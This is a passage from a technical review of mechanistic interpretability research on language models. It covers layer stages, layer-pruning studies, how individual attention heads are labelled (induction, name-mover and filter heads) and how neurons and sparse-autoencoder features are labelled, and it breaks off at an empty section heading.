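The three schemes are most alike at the end of the model, where each sets apart roughly the last tenth of the layers as the place where the model settles the next token. In all three, the first layers bring in context, but the schemes differ on how long this lasts. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that this mixing takes up only the first layer in some models and about a fifth of the depth in others, while the sensory band of Sonnet 4.5 takes up more than a third. The change that Lad and colleagues place at the midpoint falls inside the middle stage of the other two schemes. The three groups used different measurements on mostly different models, so some disagreement is unsurprising.

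### The middle band of Claude Sonnet 4.5

Gurnee and colleagues sampled 25 evenly spaced layers and numbered them on a scale from 0 to 100. For each layer, they computed how similar every lens vector is to every other, then compared these patterns of similarity between layers. The layers fell into three blocks, a long one in the middle and a shorter one on each side. Because the sampled layers are about four points apart, the boundaries between blocks could be located only to within about four points.

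Other statistics change at about the same depths. In the first third of the model, the lens's scores look close to random, and no tokens stand out. From about layer 38, a few tokens stand out, and the same token tends to stay at the top over neighbouring positions, as one would expect of a topic or a plan. The lens vectors also spread out from a small part of the residual stream to most of it. After about layer 92, the top token changes from position to position again, and the lens suddenly becomes much better at predicting the model's next token.

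These measurements all use the same lens, so they are not independent evidence for the boundaries. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the early band may look empty only because the lens fails there, and the R-lens results make this explanation more plausible. Gurnee and colleagues also note that sampling makes the boundaries look sharper than they are, and that the change is more gradual in some models.

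They therefore ran an experiment whose main measurement does not involve the lens. They took a sentence such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___" and filled the gap with a blend of two countries' embeddings:

$$e = (1-\alpha)\,e_B + \alpha\,e_A$$

With A as Japan and B as France, α = 0.3 gives a token that is 30% Japan. They used sixteen pairs of countries and forty sentences, and varied α from 0 to 1. At every layer, they measured how far the state at the blended token, h_α, had moved from the pure-B state to the pure-A state:

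$$s = \frac{(h_\alpha - h_B)\cdot(h_A - h_B)}{\lVert h_A - h_B\rVert^2}$$

If a layer passed the blend along unchanged, α = 0.3 would give s = 0.3. The early layers come close to this, with s rising smoothly as α rises. From about layer 38, s stays near 0 or 1 and switches abruptly at some threshold α. Even with the most ambiguous blends, the states in individual sentences tend to favour one country instead of staying in between.

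This is the best evidence that the boundary at 38% is a property of the model and not of the lens. But the experiment covers only country names, and it uses embeddings that never occur in ordinary text. Sonnet 4.5 may resolve the meaning of a sarcastic remark or an ambiguous pronoun at a different depth from the one where it determines which country a token names.

### Deleting and swapping layers

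A more direct way to learn what a layer does is to run the model without it. Lad and colleagues deleted single layers, passing the residual stream on unchanged, and also swapped neighbouring layers. They compared the results with the intact model's on a million tokens of text.

Damage to the first layer left the model's predictions close to random. Swapping the last two layers was similarly destructive in Pythia models, though GPT-2 models mostly kept their predictions. The layers in between mattered much less. Overall, the models kept 72 to 95% of their original prediction accuracy after deletions and swaps, without retraining, and models with more layers were more robust.

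Swapping did less harm than deleting, and the arithmetic of the residual stream helps explain why. If two neighbouring layers add f and then g to the stream, the normal and swapped results are

$$h + f(h) + g\big(h + f(h)\big) \qquad\text{and}\qquad h + g(h) + f\big(h + g(h)\big)$$

The two are nearly equal if neither layer's output depends much on what the other adds. Deleting the first layer removes f entirely, whether or not the next layer's output depends on it.

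These small effects suggest that neighbouring layers often do similar work in small steps, or that later components make up for what is missing, as some attention heads do. They count against the idea that each layer does one distinct job and passes the result to the next. If layer 15 found the subject of a sentence and layer 16 used it to choose a verb, swapping them would make layer 16 choose the verb before the subject had been found.

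However, an average over a million tokens can hide a specialised job. Suppose a layer only predicts closing brackets, and one token in fifty is a closing bracket. Deleting the layer would leave 98% of predictions intact, so a researcher might conclude that it does very little. To detect such jobs, researchers have to test particular abilities.

### How the test changes a layer's importance

Song, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, removed layers from LLaMA-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B and tested them on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. When they scored the models by the probabilities they gave to the answer options, only the first few layers had much effect on accuracy. When the models wrote out their answers, removing middle and deep layers also caused large drops in accuracy. The questions and models were the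 same, so the difference came from the scoring method.

The effect of removing a layer also depends on the task. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a text, removing an early layer of LLaMA-3.1-8B lowered accuracy by up to 30 percentage points, but removing a middle or late layer made almost no difference. When the model had to look up a value by its key, removing one of the first few layers lowered accuracy by up to 80 points, and removing a later one again made little difference. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that models solve step by step, removing layer 6, 23 or 35 of Qwen3-8B lowered accuracy substantially, by more than 50 points in the worst cases.

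Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains*, found an even larger contrast in Qwen3-8B. Its MMLU score declined gradually as they removed more layers, but its score on AIME24, a mathematics competition, was close to zero once 10% of the layers were gone. In a test that varied how long the model could reason, it performed fairly well with one layer removed but not with two or three removed. A smaller model with one layer missing often repeated the same deduction or kept expressing doubt about a correct one.

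It is tempting to call the critical layers "reasoning layers", but long answers also magnify small errors. If the damage causes a fatal mistake at one token in a thousand, a one-token answer survives 99.9% of the time, whereas an answer of 3,000 tokens survives only

$$0.999^{3000} \approx 5\%$$

of the time, assuming the mistakes are independent and the model never corrects them. A layer could therefore look essential to reasoning when removing it just makes the model slightly less reliable at everything.

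Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) show in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* that this is not the whole explanation. They asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "What is (7 + 5) - 6?" and scored only the first token of its answer. Accuracy still fell sharply when they removed certain layers near the middle. Removing layer 23 of Qwen-2.5-7B made the model write code with unbalanced brackets much more often. When they removed layer 24 of Mistral-7B, the model gave valid answers but then rambled on.

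The sharp drops in mathematics and coding came at different layers in different models, and most layers made little difference to summaries. A label like "the bracket layer" would therefore apply to one model at most. Even for Qwen, the experiment shows only that the model needs layer 23 to balance brackets, not that the layer tracks them. Layer 23 may supply something that a later layer uses to track them.

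### The dispute over extra depth

If layers do similar work in small steps, a deeper model may just take smaller steps. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) argue in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* that this is largely what happens. In Llama 3.1 70B, layers in the second half change the residual stream much less, relative to its length, than layers in the first half. When Csordás and colleagues skipped a second-half layer at early positions only, it made very little difference at later positions, although these layers still mattered for the token the model was about to produce. They conclude that the second half mostly refines the current prediction and does not compute results for later use.

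They also found no sign that the model used more layers for harder mathematics problems or for questions with more steps. They then trained linear maps to predict the states of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model from those of a 1.5-billion-parameter one. The maps worked best between layers at the same relative depth, as if the larger model had stretched the smaller one's computation over more layers. In *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025) similarly found that Qwen models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters use roughly the same share of their layers regardless of size, and that models trained for long reasoning do not use more.

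Training experiments support part of this account. *SHISHULM* (Kumar and Srinivasan, 2025) trained small models with no attention in roughly the last third of their layers, adding MLP blocks to keep the number of parameters about the same. At 1.5 billion parameters, the perplexity was 10.54, slightly better than the ordinary design's 10.67. Performance clearly suffered when fewer than about half of the attention layers remained. So late layers can do without moving information between tokens, at least in small models. However, the benchmarks were mostly multiple-choice tests, which Song and colleagues found insensitive to late layers.

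*Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?* (Curth, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026), however, found some evidence that models use more layers for harder problems. The models had to work out family relationships from short stories, which took between two and ten steps. In one story, Michael's son John has a sister, Elizabeth, and the model has to work out that she is Michael's daughter. In several of the larger models, including Llama-3.1-8B, the logit lens began to give plausible answers several layers earlier for the easier stories than for the harder ones. Smaller models showed little difference. Patching experiments also indicated that models generally use more layers to combine information when a story requires more steps. The effect was clearer after fine-tuning on the task.

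The studies may disagree partly because they measured different tokens. Csordás and colleagues and the Qwen study averaged over all the tokens of an answer, while Curth and colleagues measured only the token that required the reasoning. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026) find that when a model recalls a fact such as "New York City", the first token takes more layers to emerge than the rest. They also find that words like "the" emerge in earlier layers than nouns and verbs. Averaging over an answer could therefore hide that a few hard tokens take more layers. In *Depth-Wise Inference Dynamics in Transformers*, Nishikawa, Suzuki and Tagawa (2026) switch off attention from a chosen layer onwards. The predictions generally change less when that layer is later, but the pattern differs between tokens of the same prompt.

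A model can also build one result on another without using more layers for harder problems. In the three-step calculation that Opus 4.5 did silently, each result mattered in later layers than the one before. That order is hard to reconcile with the idea that layers only make small adjustments to the prediction. The finding that most late layers mainly affect the current token has better support than the claim that models do not use depth to combine intermediate results.

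### How specific a layer's label can be

A layer's position can justify a label such as "a late layer, which mainly adjusts the next-token prediction and passes little on to later tokens". This label leads to testable predictions, which the layer-skipping experiments in Llama confirm. It also transfers between models better than a layer number does, because layers in the two Qwen models matched by relative depth. But the label describes a whole range of layers, and the evidence doesn't support giving layers 60 and 61 of an 80-layer model different labels based on their position.

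Even these broad labels depend on the model's design. The stages they describe are common in standard transformers, but a language model can work without them. *Attention Projection Mixing with Exogenous Anchors* found that models with gated attention, which can scale down what attention adds, show no clear compression phase. Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, studied models that run the same layers several times, including Ouro and Huginn. In Ouro, each pass resembled the full depth of an ordinary Llama model. Huginn, which rescales the residual stream at every layer, had stages unlike those of any ordinary model the researchers knew of.

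Layers near the start of the model can be labelled more precisely. Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, used activation patching to trace how Llama2-7B assembles English words from fragments, and located the process in layer 1. The attention heads bring information from the earlier fragments to the last one, and the MLP block combines it with the last fragment's own embedding. This is close to a full role label, but it describes the heads and the MLP block separately. The parts of a layer also differ near the end of Qwen3-8B, where Song and colleagues found that removing certain single heads from layer 35 lowered accuracy on GSM8K by about 60 points, while removing most of the others made little or no difference. The label "reasoning layer" would therefore be too broad for layer 35, because the effect depends on only a few of its heads.

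## What individual attention heads do

A label for a single attention head has to cover both where the head looks and what it copies. At position t, the head adds

$$o_t = \sum_{s \le t} A_{t,s}\; h_s W_{VO}$$

to the residual stream, where A_{t,s} are the attention weights, h_s is the stream at position s and W_VO is the product of the value and output matrices. The label "attends to names" describes only the weights A. It leaves open whether the head then raises or lowers the score of the name, and GPT-2 small has heads of each kind.

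### The induction head

Suppose a text introduces someone as "Ada Quill" and later reaches the word "Ada" again. A model that has never seen this name can still predict "Quill", using two heads in different layers:

1. At "Quill", a previous-token head attends to the position just before it and adds a vector that marks "Quill" as preceded by "Ada".
2. At the second "Ada", an induction head in a later layer produces a query that matches this mark, so most of its attention goes to "Quill".
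3. The induction head copies from that position, which raises the score of "Quill" as the next token.

*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains why one layer is not enough. Before the first head acts, "Quill" and the second "Ada" share no information, so no query at the second "Ada" could single out "Quill".

This is the clearest case of a role label that names an algorithm. Researchers can use the label to predict what the head will do on text they haven't tried, such as a string of random tokens repeated twice. They can also predict that the head will stop attending to the right token if they remove the previous-token head.

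*Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) ranks heads by how far their attention departs from what the token types alone would predict. Three induction heads are in the top twenty, but the previous-token heads that feed them are near the bottom. A search for heads that respond to context would therefore find the induction heads but miss the other half of the mechanism.

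### The indirect-object circuit and its backups

GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In 2023, Kevin Wang and colleagues traced this behaviour to 26 of the model's 144 heads, which they sorted into seven classes. *HydraHead* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls this analysis the canonical worked example of finding a circuit head by head.

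Duplicate-token, previous-token and induction heads detect that "John" has occurred twice. Inhibition heads use this to steer attention away from "John", and three name-mover heads copy the remaining name to the output. Negative name movers lower the score of the name being copied. Backup name movers, the seventh class, contribute little until someone removes the name movers, and then take over much of the copying.

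*Copy Suppression* (2023) distinguishes two ways in which later heads make up for the loss of the name movers and push the score of "Mary" back up. Backup heads attend less to a name that the name movers are already promoting, so without the name movers they attend to it more and raise its score. Negative heads attend to a name because other heads have promoted it, and they lower its score. When nothing promotes the name, they attend to it less and suppress it less.

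This self-repair makes a single ablation understate what a head does. Suppose a name mover directly adds 2.0 to the score of "Mary", but removing it lowers the score by only 0.5. The later components have supplied

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} + \text{direct effect} = -0.5 + 2.0 = 1.5$$

and a researcher who saw only the final drop would credit the head with a quarter of its contribution. Ablating a backup head alone would also show almost nothing, although it has a job. To find that job, one has to remove the name movers first.

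The effect also occurs outside this circuit. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured it for every head in Pythia-1B, using the 2% of a million tokens where that head's direct effect was largest. For many heads in later layers, the model restored part of the lost effect, though a small, noticeable loss remained. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that when they ablated a whole attention layer, another layer compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and would have been an obvious reason for a model to learn backups.

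### Labelling heads from their weights

The indirect-object circuit covers 26 heads on one kind of sentence. The nearest thing to a method for labelling every head is MAPS, which Elhelo and Geva (2024) introduced in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*. It doesn't run the model at all. It builds a matrix with one row and one column per vocabulary token:

$$M = E\,W_{VO}\,U$$

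E is the embedding matrix and U is the unembedding matrix, both written here with one column per token. The row for "France" shows how much the head would raise each token's score if it copied from "France". For most models, Elhelo and Geva first pass the embeddings through the model's first MLP block.

They then score the matrix against a known relation R, such as country to capital, using a list D_R of pairs (s, t):

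$$\phi_R(M) = \frac{1}{|D_R|}\sum_{(s,t)\in D_R} \mathbb{1}\big[t \in \mathrm{topk}(m_s)\big]$$

Here m_s is the row for s, and k is usually 10, or 25 for Llama models, whose vocabulary is larger. If the capital is among the ten highest entries for 30 out of 40 countries, the score is 0.75. A head counts as implementing the relation if its score is at least 0.15. This threshold is low, but random matrices almost never reach it. In GPT-2 xl, 250 of the 1,200 trained heads implemented at least one of the tested relations, compared with 5 of the random matrices. In the other five models, no random matrix did.

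Across six models and 20 relations, the scores were mostly good predictors of what the heads wrote when the models ran. In Llama-3.1 8B, most correlations were between 0.7 and 0.95 when each head could attend only to the word in question. Elhelo and Geva also ran causal tests on 13 of the relations, removing heads in order of their score. The table gives some of the results.

| Model and relation | Heads removed | Accuracy before | After removing these heads | After removing random heads |
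|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 12B, country to capital | 75 | 97% | 0% | 95% |
| Pythia 12B, adjective to comparative | 150 | 91% | 20% | 82% |
| Llama-3.1 8B, country to capital | 19 | 89% | 22% | 91% |
| Llama-3.1 8B, noun to pronoun | 35 | 98% | 98% | 99% |
| Llama-3.1 8B, English to Spanish | 54 | 94% | 97% | 93% |

Removing the capital heads from Pythia did not change its accuracy on other relations, but removing the comparative heads lowered it from 92% to 63%. The tests also removed many more heads than MAPS had labelled, since only 31 heads in Pythia 12B and 5 in Llama-3.1 8B pass the threshold for capitals. The results therefore support the ranking more than any one head's label.

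A list of 20 relations misses most of what heads could do, so Elhelo and Geva also had GPT-4o describe each head in GPT-2 xl and Pythia 6.9B. For each head, they picked the 30 tokens whose vectors W_VO lengthens most, relative to their original length, and listed the five highest-scoring outputs for each token. One Pythia head maps "week" to "months", "months" to "year" and "years" to "decades", and GPT-4o described it as extending time periods. GPT-4o found a pattern in 62% of heads, and in 60 to 96% of those in the middle and upper layers.

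Five graduate students checked a random sample of 272 heads. GPT-4o correctly judged whether a pattern existed in 80% of them, and in 87% of its mistakes it reported a pattern that the students could not see. Such errors affect about 17% of all heads, so over a quarter of the descriptions probably describe patterns that don't exist. A fairer estimate of coverage for these two models is therefore about 45%. Where a pattern existed, the students rated under 2% of the descriptions as poor.

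A head's weights alone cannot show when it will perform its labelled function. Head 8.11 of GPT-2 small has a name-copying score of 0.88. It promoted the name only 23% of the time on the prompt "This is a document about" followed by a name, but 92% of the time on a prompt with examples of names being repeated. The rates differ because of where the head attends, which MAPS does not analyse. MAPS also misses functions that cannot be expressed as pairs of single tokens, such as those involving positions or idioms, and it covers the early layers poorly.

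### Programs for where heads attend

Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, worked on the missing half. They gave Claude Sonnet 4 a summary of a head's attention on simple stories and had it write a Python program that predicts the attention weights from the text alone. The score is the overlap between the real weights A and the predicted weights Â:

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{\sum \min(A_{ij}, \hat A_{ij})}{\sum \max(A_{ij}, \hat A_{ij})}$$

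If a head puts 0.8 of its attention on the first token and 0.2 on the second, a program that puts all of it on the first token scores 0.8/1.2 = 0.67. The best program for each head scored 0.69 on average in GPT-2 small and 0.79 in a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. The programs for all 1,664 heads in four models cost about $150.

These averages make the method look better than it is. Many of the best programs mainly attend to the first token, which heads often do when they have nothing to copy. In TinyLlama, replacing up to about a quarter of the heads with programs, starting with the best-fitting, worked no better than deleting them, and Hayes and colleagues suspect that most of these heads were nearly idle. In the other two models they tested this way, the programs did better than deletion throughout. For 96% of GPT-2's heads, the best program was one Claude had written for a different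 head, so a program can fit a head's attention well without being the explanation someone would reach by studying that head.

### Filter heads and function-vector heads

The more recent label "filter head", like "induction head", names an operation. In *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025) gave a 70-billion-parameter Llama prompts such as "Options: Bus, Peach, Scooter, Phone, Pen. Find the fruit". At the last token, certain heads in the middle layers attend to "Peach". When the researchers copied these heads' queries into a prompt that asked for the vehicle in a different list, the model ranked the new list's fruit above its other items in 86% of trials.

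They had to patch many heads at once, because the other filter heads and backup mechanisms could cancel a change to a single head. They searched all 5,120 heads and selected 79. Ablating these reduced accuracy to 22.5% on questions that the intact model always answered correctly, while ablating 79 random heads left it at 99.6%.

The queries seem to carry the condition rather than the answer. Queries taken from a prompt that asked for a fruit when the list had none still worked 80% of the time. When the researchers added the queries for "fruit" and "vehicle" together, in 65% of trials the model chose the one item that was a fruit or a vehicle.

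Function-vector heads are an older type. Their outputs make up the function vectors that can replace examples in a prompt. They occupy similar layers, but when Sen Sharma and colleagues selected 79 heads of each type, only 7 were in both groups. Copying the queries of the function-vector heads transferred the condition in 0.2% of trials, and ablating these heads lowered accuracy only to 88.3%. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) similarly finds that function-vector heads and induction heads are distinct, although the two properties are correlated.

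The label "filter head" fits some tasks and prompt orders better than others. Copying these heads' queries worked 84% of the time for professions, 50% for nationalities and 4% for rhymes. Ablating the filter heads found for a counting task left 90% of the answers correct. If the question comes before the list, the model mostly uses another method, marking each item as matching or not as it processes the list. Erasing those marks lowered accuracy to 46% when the question came first, but left it at 96% when the question came last. Filter heads also exist in Llama-8B, Gemma-9B and Gemma-27B, with success rates of 82 to 86% on object categories, but only 31% on nationalities in Gemma-27B.

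### Labels taken from human psychology

*Cognitive Mirrors* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) labels attention heads by mental function, using a list of eight that includes retrieval, knowledge recall, calculation and inference. The researchers split 570 questions into 3,402 steps, assigned each step one function, and trained a classifier to predict the function from the outputs of a model's heads. They then gave each function's label to the heads that contributed most to predicting it. In Llama-3.1-8B, they labelled 59 heads for calculation and 139 for inference.

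To test the labels, they suppressed the heads and measured how often the model's answers stayed roughly the same. The most informative test crosses two functions:

| Heads suppressed in Llama-3.1-8B | Retrieval answers unchanged | Recall answers unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Random heads | 85% | 84% |
| Retrieval heads | 8% | 33% |
| Recall heads | 75% | 38% |

The retrieval heads clearly matter for retrieval, but suppressing them changed slightly more recall answers than suppressing the recall heads. On a second measure, which scores how similar the answers are, the recall heads mattered more for recall. The two groups were more distinct in Qwen3-8B. The calculation label failed in Llama-3.2-3B, where suppressing the calculation heads changed fewer calculation answers than suppressing random heads.

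The classifier could only choose among the eight functions it was given. If calculation steps contain more digits than other steps, a head that responds to digits will help the classifier identify those steps and may be labelled "calculation" without calculating anything. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that they assume one function per head, although a head may have several.

### Moving a head's state to another prompt

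Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, asks for more evidence of what a head does than ablation and probes provide. If a head selects addition, moving its activation from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt should make the model add.

One of the most promising cases was clock arithmetic in Qwen2.5-7B. Ablating five heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875, compared with at most 0.486 on other kinds of task. Restoring the leading head's normal activations on the prompt repaired 82% of the damage. Quirke then moved the activation from an addition prompt to a subtraction prompt, and the log-probability of the addition prompt's answer rose by 1.209. But it rose by 1.338 when the activation came from another subtraction prompt, so the patch had carried over general context and not the operation.

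In roughly 8 of the 15 combinations of model and task, no tested head passed. The same technique transferred known function vectors, at least into prompts that left the task open, so it can detect some portable states. Filter heads meet a similar requirement, and their test rules out the simplest failure, because the fruit in the second list was never the answer to the first prompt. The label "filter head" therefore has better support than "time-addition head", even though ablation made both kinds of head look important.

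Some labels also prove too broad when researchers vary the task. *Failure by Interference* (2025) studied how models close one, two, three or four brackets. In CodeLlama, head L30H0 works for all four numbers, while L30H2, in the same layer, works for none. Of the 12 useful heads in GPT-2 small, 11 work for only one number of brackets. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025) discusses a head that an earlier study had linked to factual recall in general. The head did poorly on a wider range of subjects and turned out to be closely tied to geography.

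### Heads with several jobs

MAPS found all three name movers and both negative name movers in GPT-2 small from their weights. It also found 21 other heads that copy names, six of which were already known as backup name movers. But each of the five original heads also scored highly on many other relations. They are called name movers because the sentences used to find them contained names. In GPT-2 medium, many of the heads that copy names in one task copy colours in another.

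*Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) estimates that about 90% of the heads in GPT-2 small do at least two different tasks, since only 14 of the 144 had ten leading features that were all closely related. The researchers checked one of the other 130 heads, head 10.2, without autoencoders. On two unrelated tasks, ablating it hurt performance more than ablating any other head in its layer.

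Sources disagree about whether larger models have more specialised heads. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), a review, states that each head performs more functions in larger models. Elhelo and Geva's counts suggest the opposite. Among heads with a label, the share with relations from more than one category falls from 38% in GPT-2 xl to 11% in Llama-3.1 70B. However, these counts cover only 20 relations between single tokens, and a head could have many other functions. The models also differ in vocabulary and attention design, so size may not be the cause.

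The way researchers select heads can also make a general head look specialised. In *Head Pursuit*, Basile, Maiorca and colleagues (2025) looked for heads in Mistral-7B that write country names. They chose one set of heads by how much of each head's output the country tokens could reconstruct, and another by the average logit-lens score of those tokens. Reversing the sign of the first set's outputs damaged answers about countries more than other answers, while doing the same to the second set damaged both equally.

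A few heads are necessary for almost any task. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) found such "universal heads" in the first two layers of several Llama and Qwen models. Without head L1H29, Llama 3.1 8B assigns extremely low probability to every option in multiple-choice questions about arithmetic, science or common sense. Someone who tested only arithmetic after removing this head could easily mistake it for an arithmetic head, so the researchers excluded universal heads before looking for task-specific ones.

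## What neurons and learned features stand for

GPT-2 XL has 1,200 attention heads and 307,200 MLP neurons. A neuron is simpler than a head, since it works at one position and always writes the same vector, but nobody can study hundreds of thousands of them by hand. In 2023, researchers began using language models to write the labels. The first results were so poor that much of the field turned to units found by training a second network. In 2026, several groups went back to neurons and found them much easier to label than expected.

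### A detector attached to a fixed vector

In most recent models, a neuron takes two measurements of the residual stream h and multiplies them:

$$a = \mathrm{SiLU}(g \cdot h)\,(u \cdot h), \qquad h \leftarrow h + a\,w$$

Here g, u and w are learned vectors, and a is the neuron's activation. The function SiLU(x) = x · sigmoid(x) leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero, so the first measurement acts as a gate. If g · h = 4 and u · h = −2, the gate outputs about 3.93 and the activation is about −7.9, so the neuron subtracts about 7.9 times w from the stream.

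A neuron's positive and negative activations push the stream in opposite directions, and different texts can cause each. Cammarata calls the two signs the neuron's poles and counts them separately. The gate of the "John" neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is open only when the neuron's activation is negative, so "John" is a token that −w promotes.

### Having a model write the label

*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) describes the method that Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in 2023. For each neuron in GPT-2 XL, they collected the five excerpts of 64 tokens on which it was most active. They set negative activations to zero, rescaled the others to whole numbers from 0 to 10, and had GPT-4 describe what the neuron responds to. GPT-4 then received only the description and predicted the neuron's activation on every token of new texts. The score is the correlation between the predicted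 activations â and the real ones:

$$\mathrm{score} = \frac{\sum_t (\hat a_t - \bar{\hat a})(a_t - \bar a)}{\sqrt{\sum_t (\hat a_t - \bar{\hat a})^2 \;\sum_t (a_t - \bar a)^2}}$$

The bars mark averages over the tokens t. The score is 1 for a perfect description and about 0 for a useless one. Suppose a neuron's activation is 10 on two of ten tokens, one in web code and one in a conversation, and 0 on the rest. A description that mentions only web code leads to a prediction of 10 on the first token and 0 elsewhere. That description scores 80/√(90 × 160) = 0.67, although it misses half of what the neuron responds to.

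Only about 1,000 neurons, or 0.33%, had a description that scored 0.8 or more. Cammarata, who started the project, puts the share of interpretable neurons at about 1.7% by the project's most generous measure. In the same year, Anthropic researchers rated the neurons of a small one-layer model on a scale that went up to 14. The median neuron scored 0, which meant the rater could not form any hypothesis about it.

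The method may have caused some of this. For example, setting negative activations to zero would erase the "John" neuron. Later pipelines were also more thorough in labelling each neuron. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Choi and colleagues had a language model write 20 descriptions of each neuron, then kept the one that let a specially trained simulator best predict the neuron's activations.

Tigges and colleagues had AI agents run experiments on the neurons of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B before describing them. Given a description, a judge model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is easy, because both "places in Colorado" and "places in the United States" would pass for a neuron that responds to Colorado. In a harder test, the researchers replaced a neuron's strong activations with ones simulated from the description. This undid 73% of the reversible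 damage from ablating the neuron. Using the descriptions, a model could also write texts that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens.

These figures can't be compared directly with the ones from 2023, because they measure different things. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) finds that choices in the labelling pipeline account for most of the variation in such scores. A neuron's description can score highly even when the neuron has more than one meaning. *DUNE* (2026) reports a score of 0.93 for the description of a neuron in the smallest Gemma 3 model that responds to both mathematical notation and everyday prose. The description of another neuron, which responds to web styling and conversational prose, scored 0.64.

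### What a label drawn from inputs misses

All these scores test whether a description predicts when a neuron is active, not whether it describes the neuron's effect on the model's output. One neuron in layer 23 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has the automatic label "the phrase 'is' when referring to state capitals". Arora and colleagues varied its activation between zero and twice its normal value on 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" In most cases, they could change the model's top answer from the capital to the state. The neuron makes the model more likely to name the capital, which a reader might guess from the label but couldn't be sure of without the experiment.

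Labels based on inputs can also make a neuron look more mixed than it is. Cammarata discusses a neuron for the Titanic that seemed to have several unrelated functions. Many of its odd activations came just before the word "boat". The labelling tool missed this because it used only the text before each activation, not the word that came next.

*ADAG* (2026), a later pipeline from Arora's group, therefore generates separate descriptions of the text that activates a neuron and the continuations the neuron contributes to. A researcher can also apply a lens to the neuron's output vector w.

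### From mixed neurons to sparse autoencoders

In 2023, most researchers attributed the poor scores to the neurons rather than to the labels. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Anthropic (2023) argued that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding, because so many neurons respond to unrelated things. Superposition could explain this, because a model that stores overlapping features would use each neuron for several of them.

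A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to undo this mixing. It has an encoder, which turns an activation h into a long list z of feature strengths, and a decoder, which rebuilds the activation from them:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\,h + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = \sum_i z_i\,d_i + b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and d_i is the direction of feature i. Training minimises

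$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_h\Big[\lVert h - \hat h\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i\Big]$$

The first term penalises a poor reconstruction, and the second penalises using many features or strong ones. A larger λ leads to fewer active features and a less accurate reconstruction. Some newer designs instead fix how many features may be active. Researchers hope that the few features active on a text will be the concepts the model uses there. They can then label each feature with the same pipeline they use for neurons.

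Anthropic's 2023 study split a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features. *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* (2026) notes that a follow-up extracted roughly 34 million from Claude 3 Sonnet. One of these stands for the Golden Gate Bridge. A reader in the online discussion *i am the golden gate bridge* explains that the features respond to their subject in different languages and in both text and images, and that the features nearest to the bridge feature concern other things in San Francisco and California. Anthropic also published 1,000 randomly chosen features from each training run, so readers can judge ordinary features too.

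### Errors, splitting and absorption

An SAE does not rebuild the activation exactly, and the difference h − ĥ, which can matter a great deal, has no label. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that when activations rebuilt by the best SAEs of that time replaced the originals at one layer, the model usually predicted text only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. Bushnaq thought that many people outside interpretability research didn't realise this, perhaps partly because nearly all papers on SAEs report the loss on a linear scale, which makes a rise from 1.5 to 2.0 look no worse than one from 4.5 to 5.0. Neel Nanda replied that the conversion to compute is hard to do accurately, but agreed with the general point.

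The number of features is also largely the researcher's choice. A larger SAE may replace one feature for dogs with several for particular breeds, which is called feature splitting. Each narrower label may be correct, but researchers can't use the count to tell how many concepts the model has or what share they have found.

Feature absorption is harder to notice, because it makes a good label fail only on particular words. Suppose the model has one direction for words that start with S and another, perpendicular to it, for the word "short". On "short", both are present with strength 1. An SAE could represent them with two separate features, at a total penalty of 1 + 1 = 2, or with one feature that points halfway between the two directions. The single feature rebuilds the same activation with strength √2, so its penalty is only about 1.41. The training objective therefore favours the combined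 feature, and the "starts with S" feature stays off on "short". Someone relying on the "starts with S" label would wrongly conclude that the model had not represented the first letter.

Another assumption behind SAEs is that a direction keeps its meaning when its strength changes. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single direction that steers a model towards four different tasks, depending on its strength. Hewitt also found pairs of directions that each steer towards one task but, when added together, steer towards an unrelated third. Hewitt trained these directions to behave this way, so they don't show that ordinary features do. Still, a feature's label may be accurate only at some strengths. The same could apply to neurons, which add a fixed vector at varying strengths.

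### Different seeds and random features

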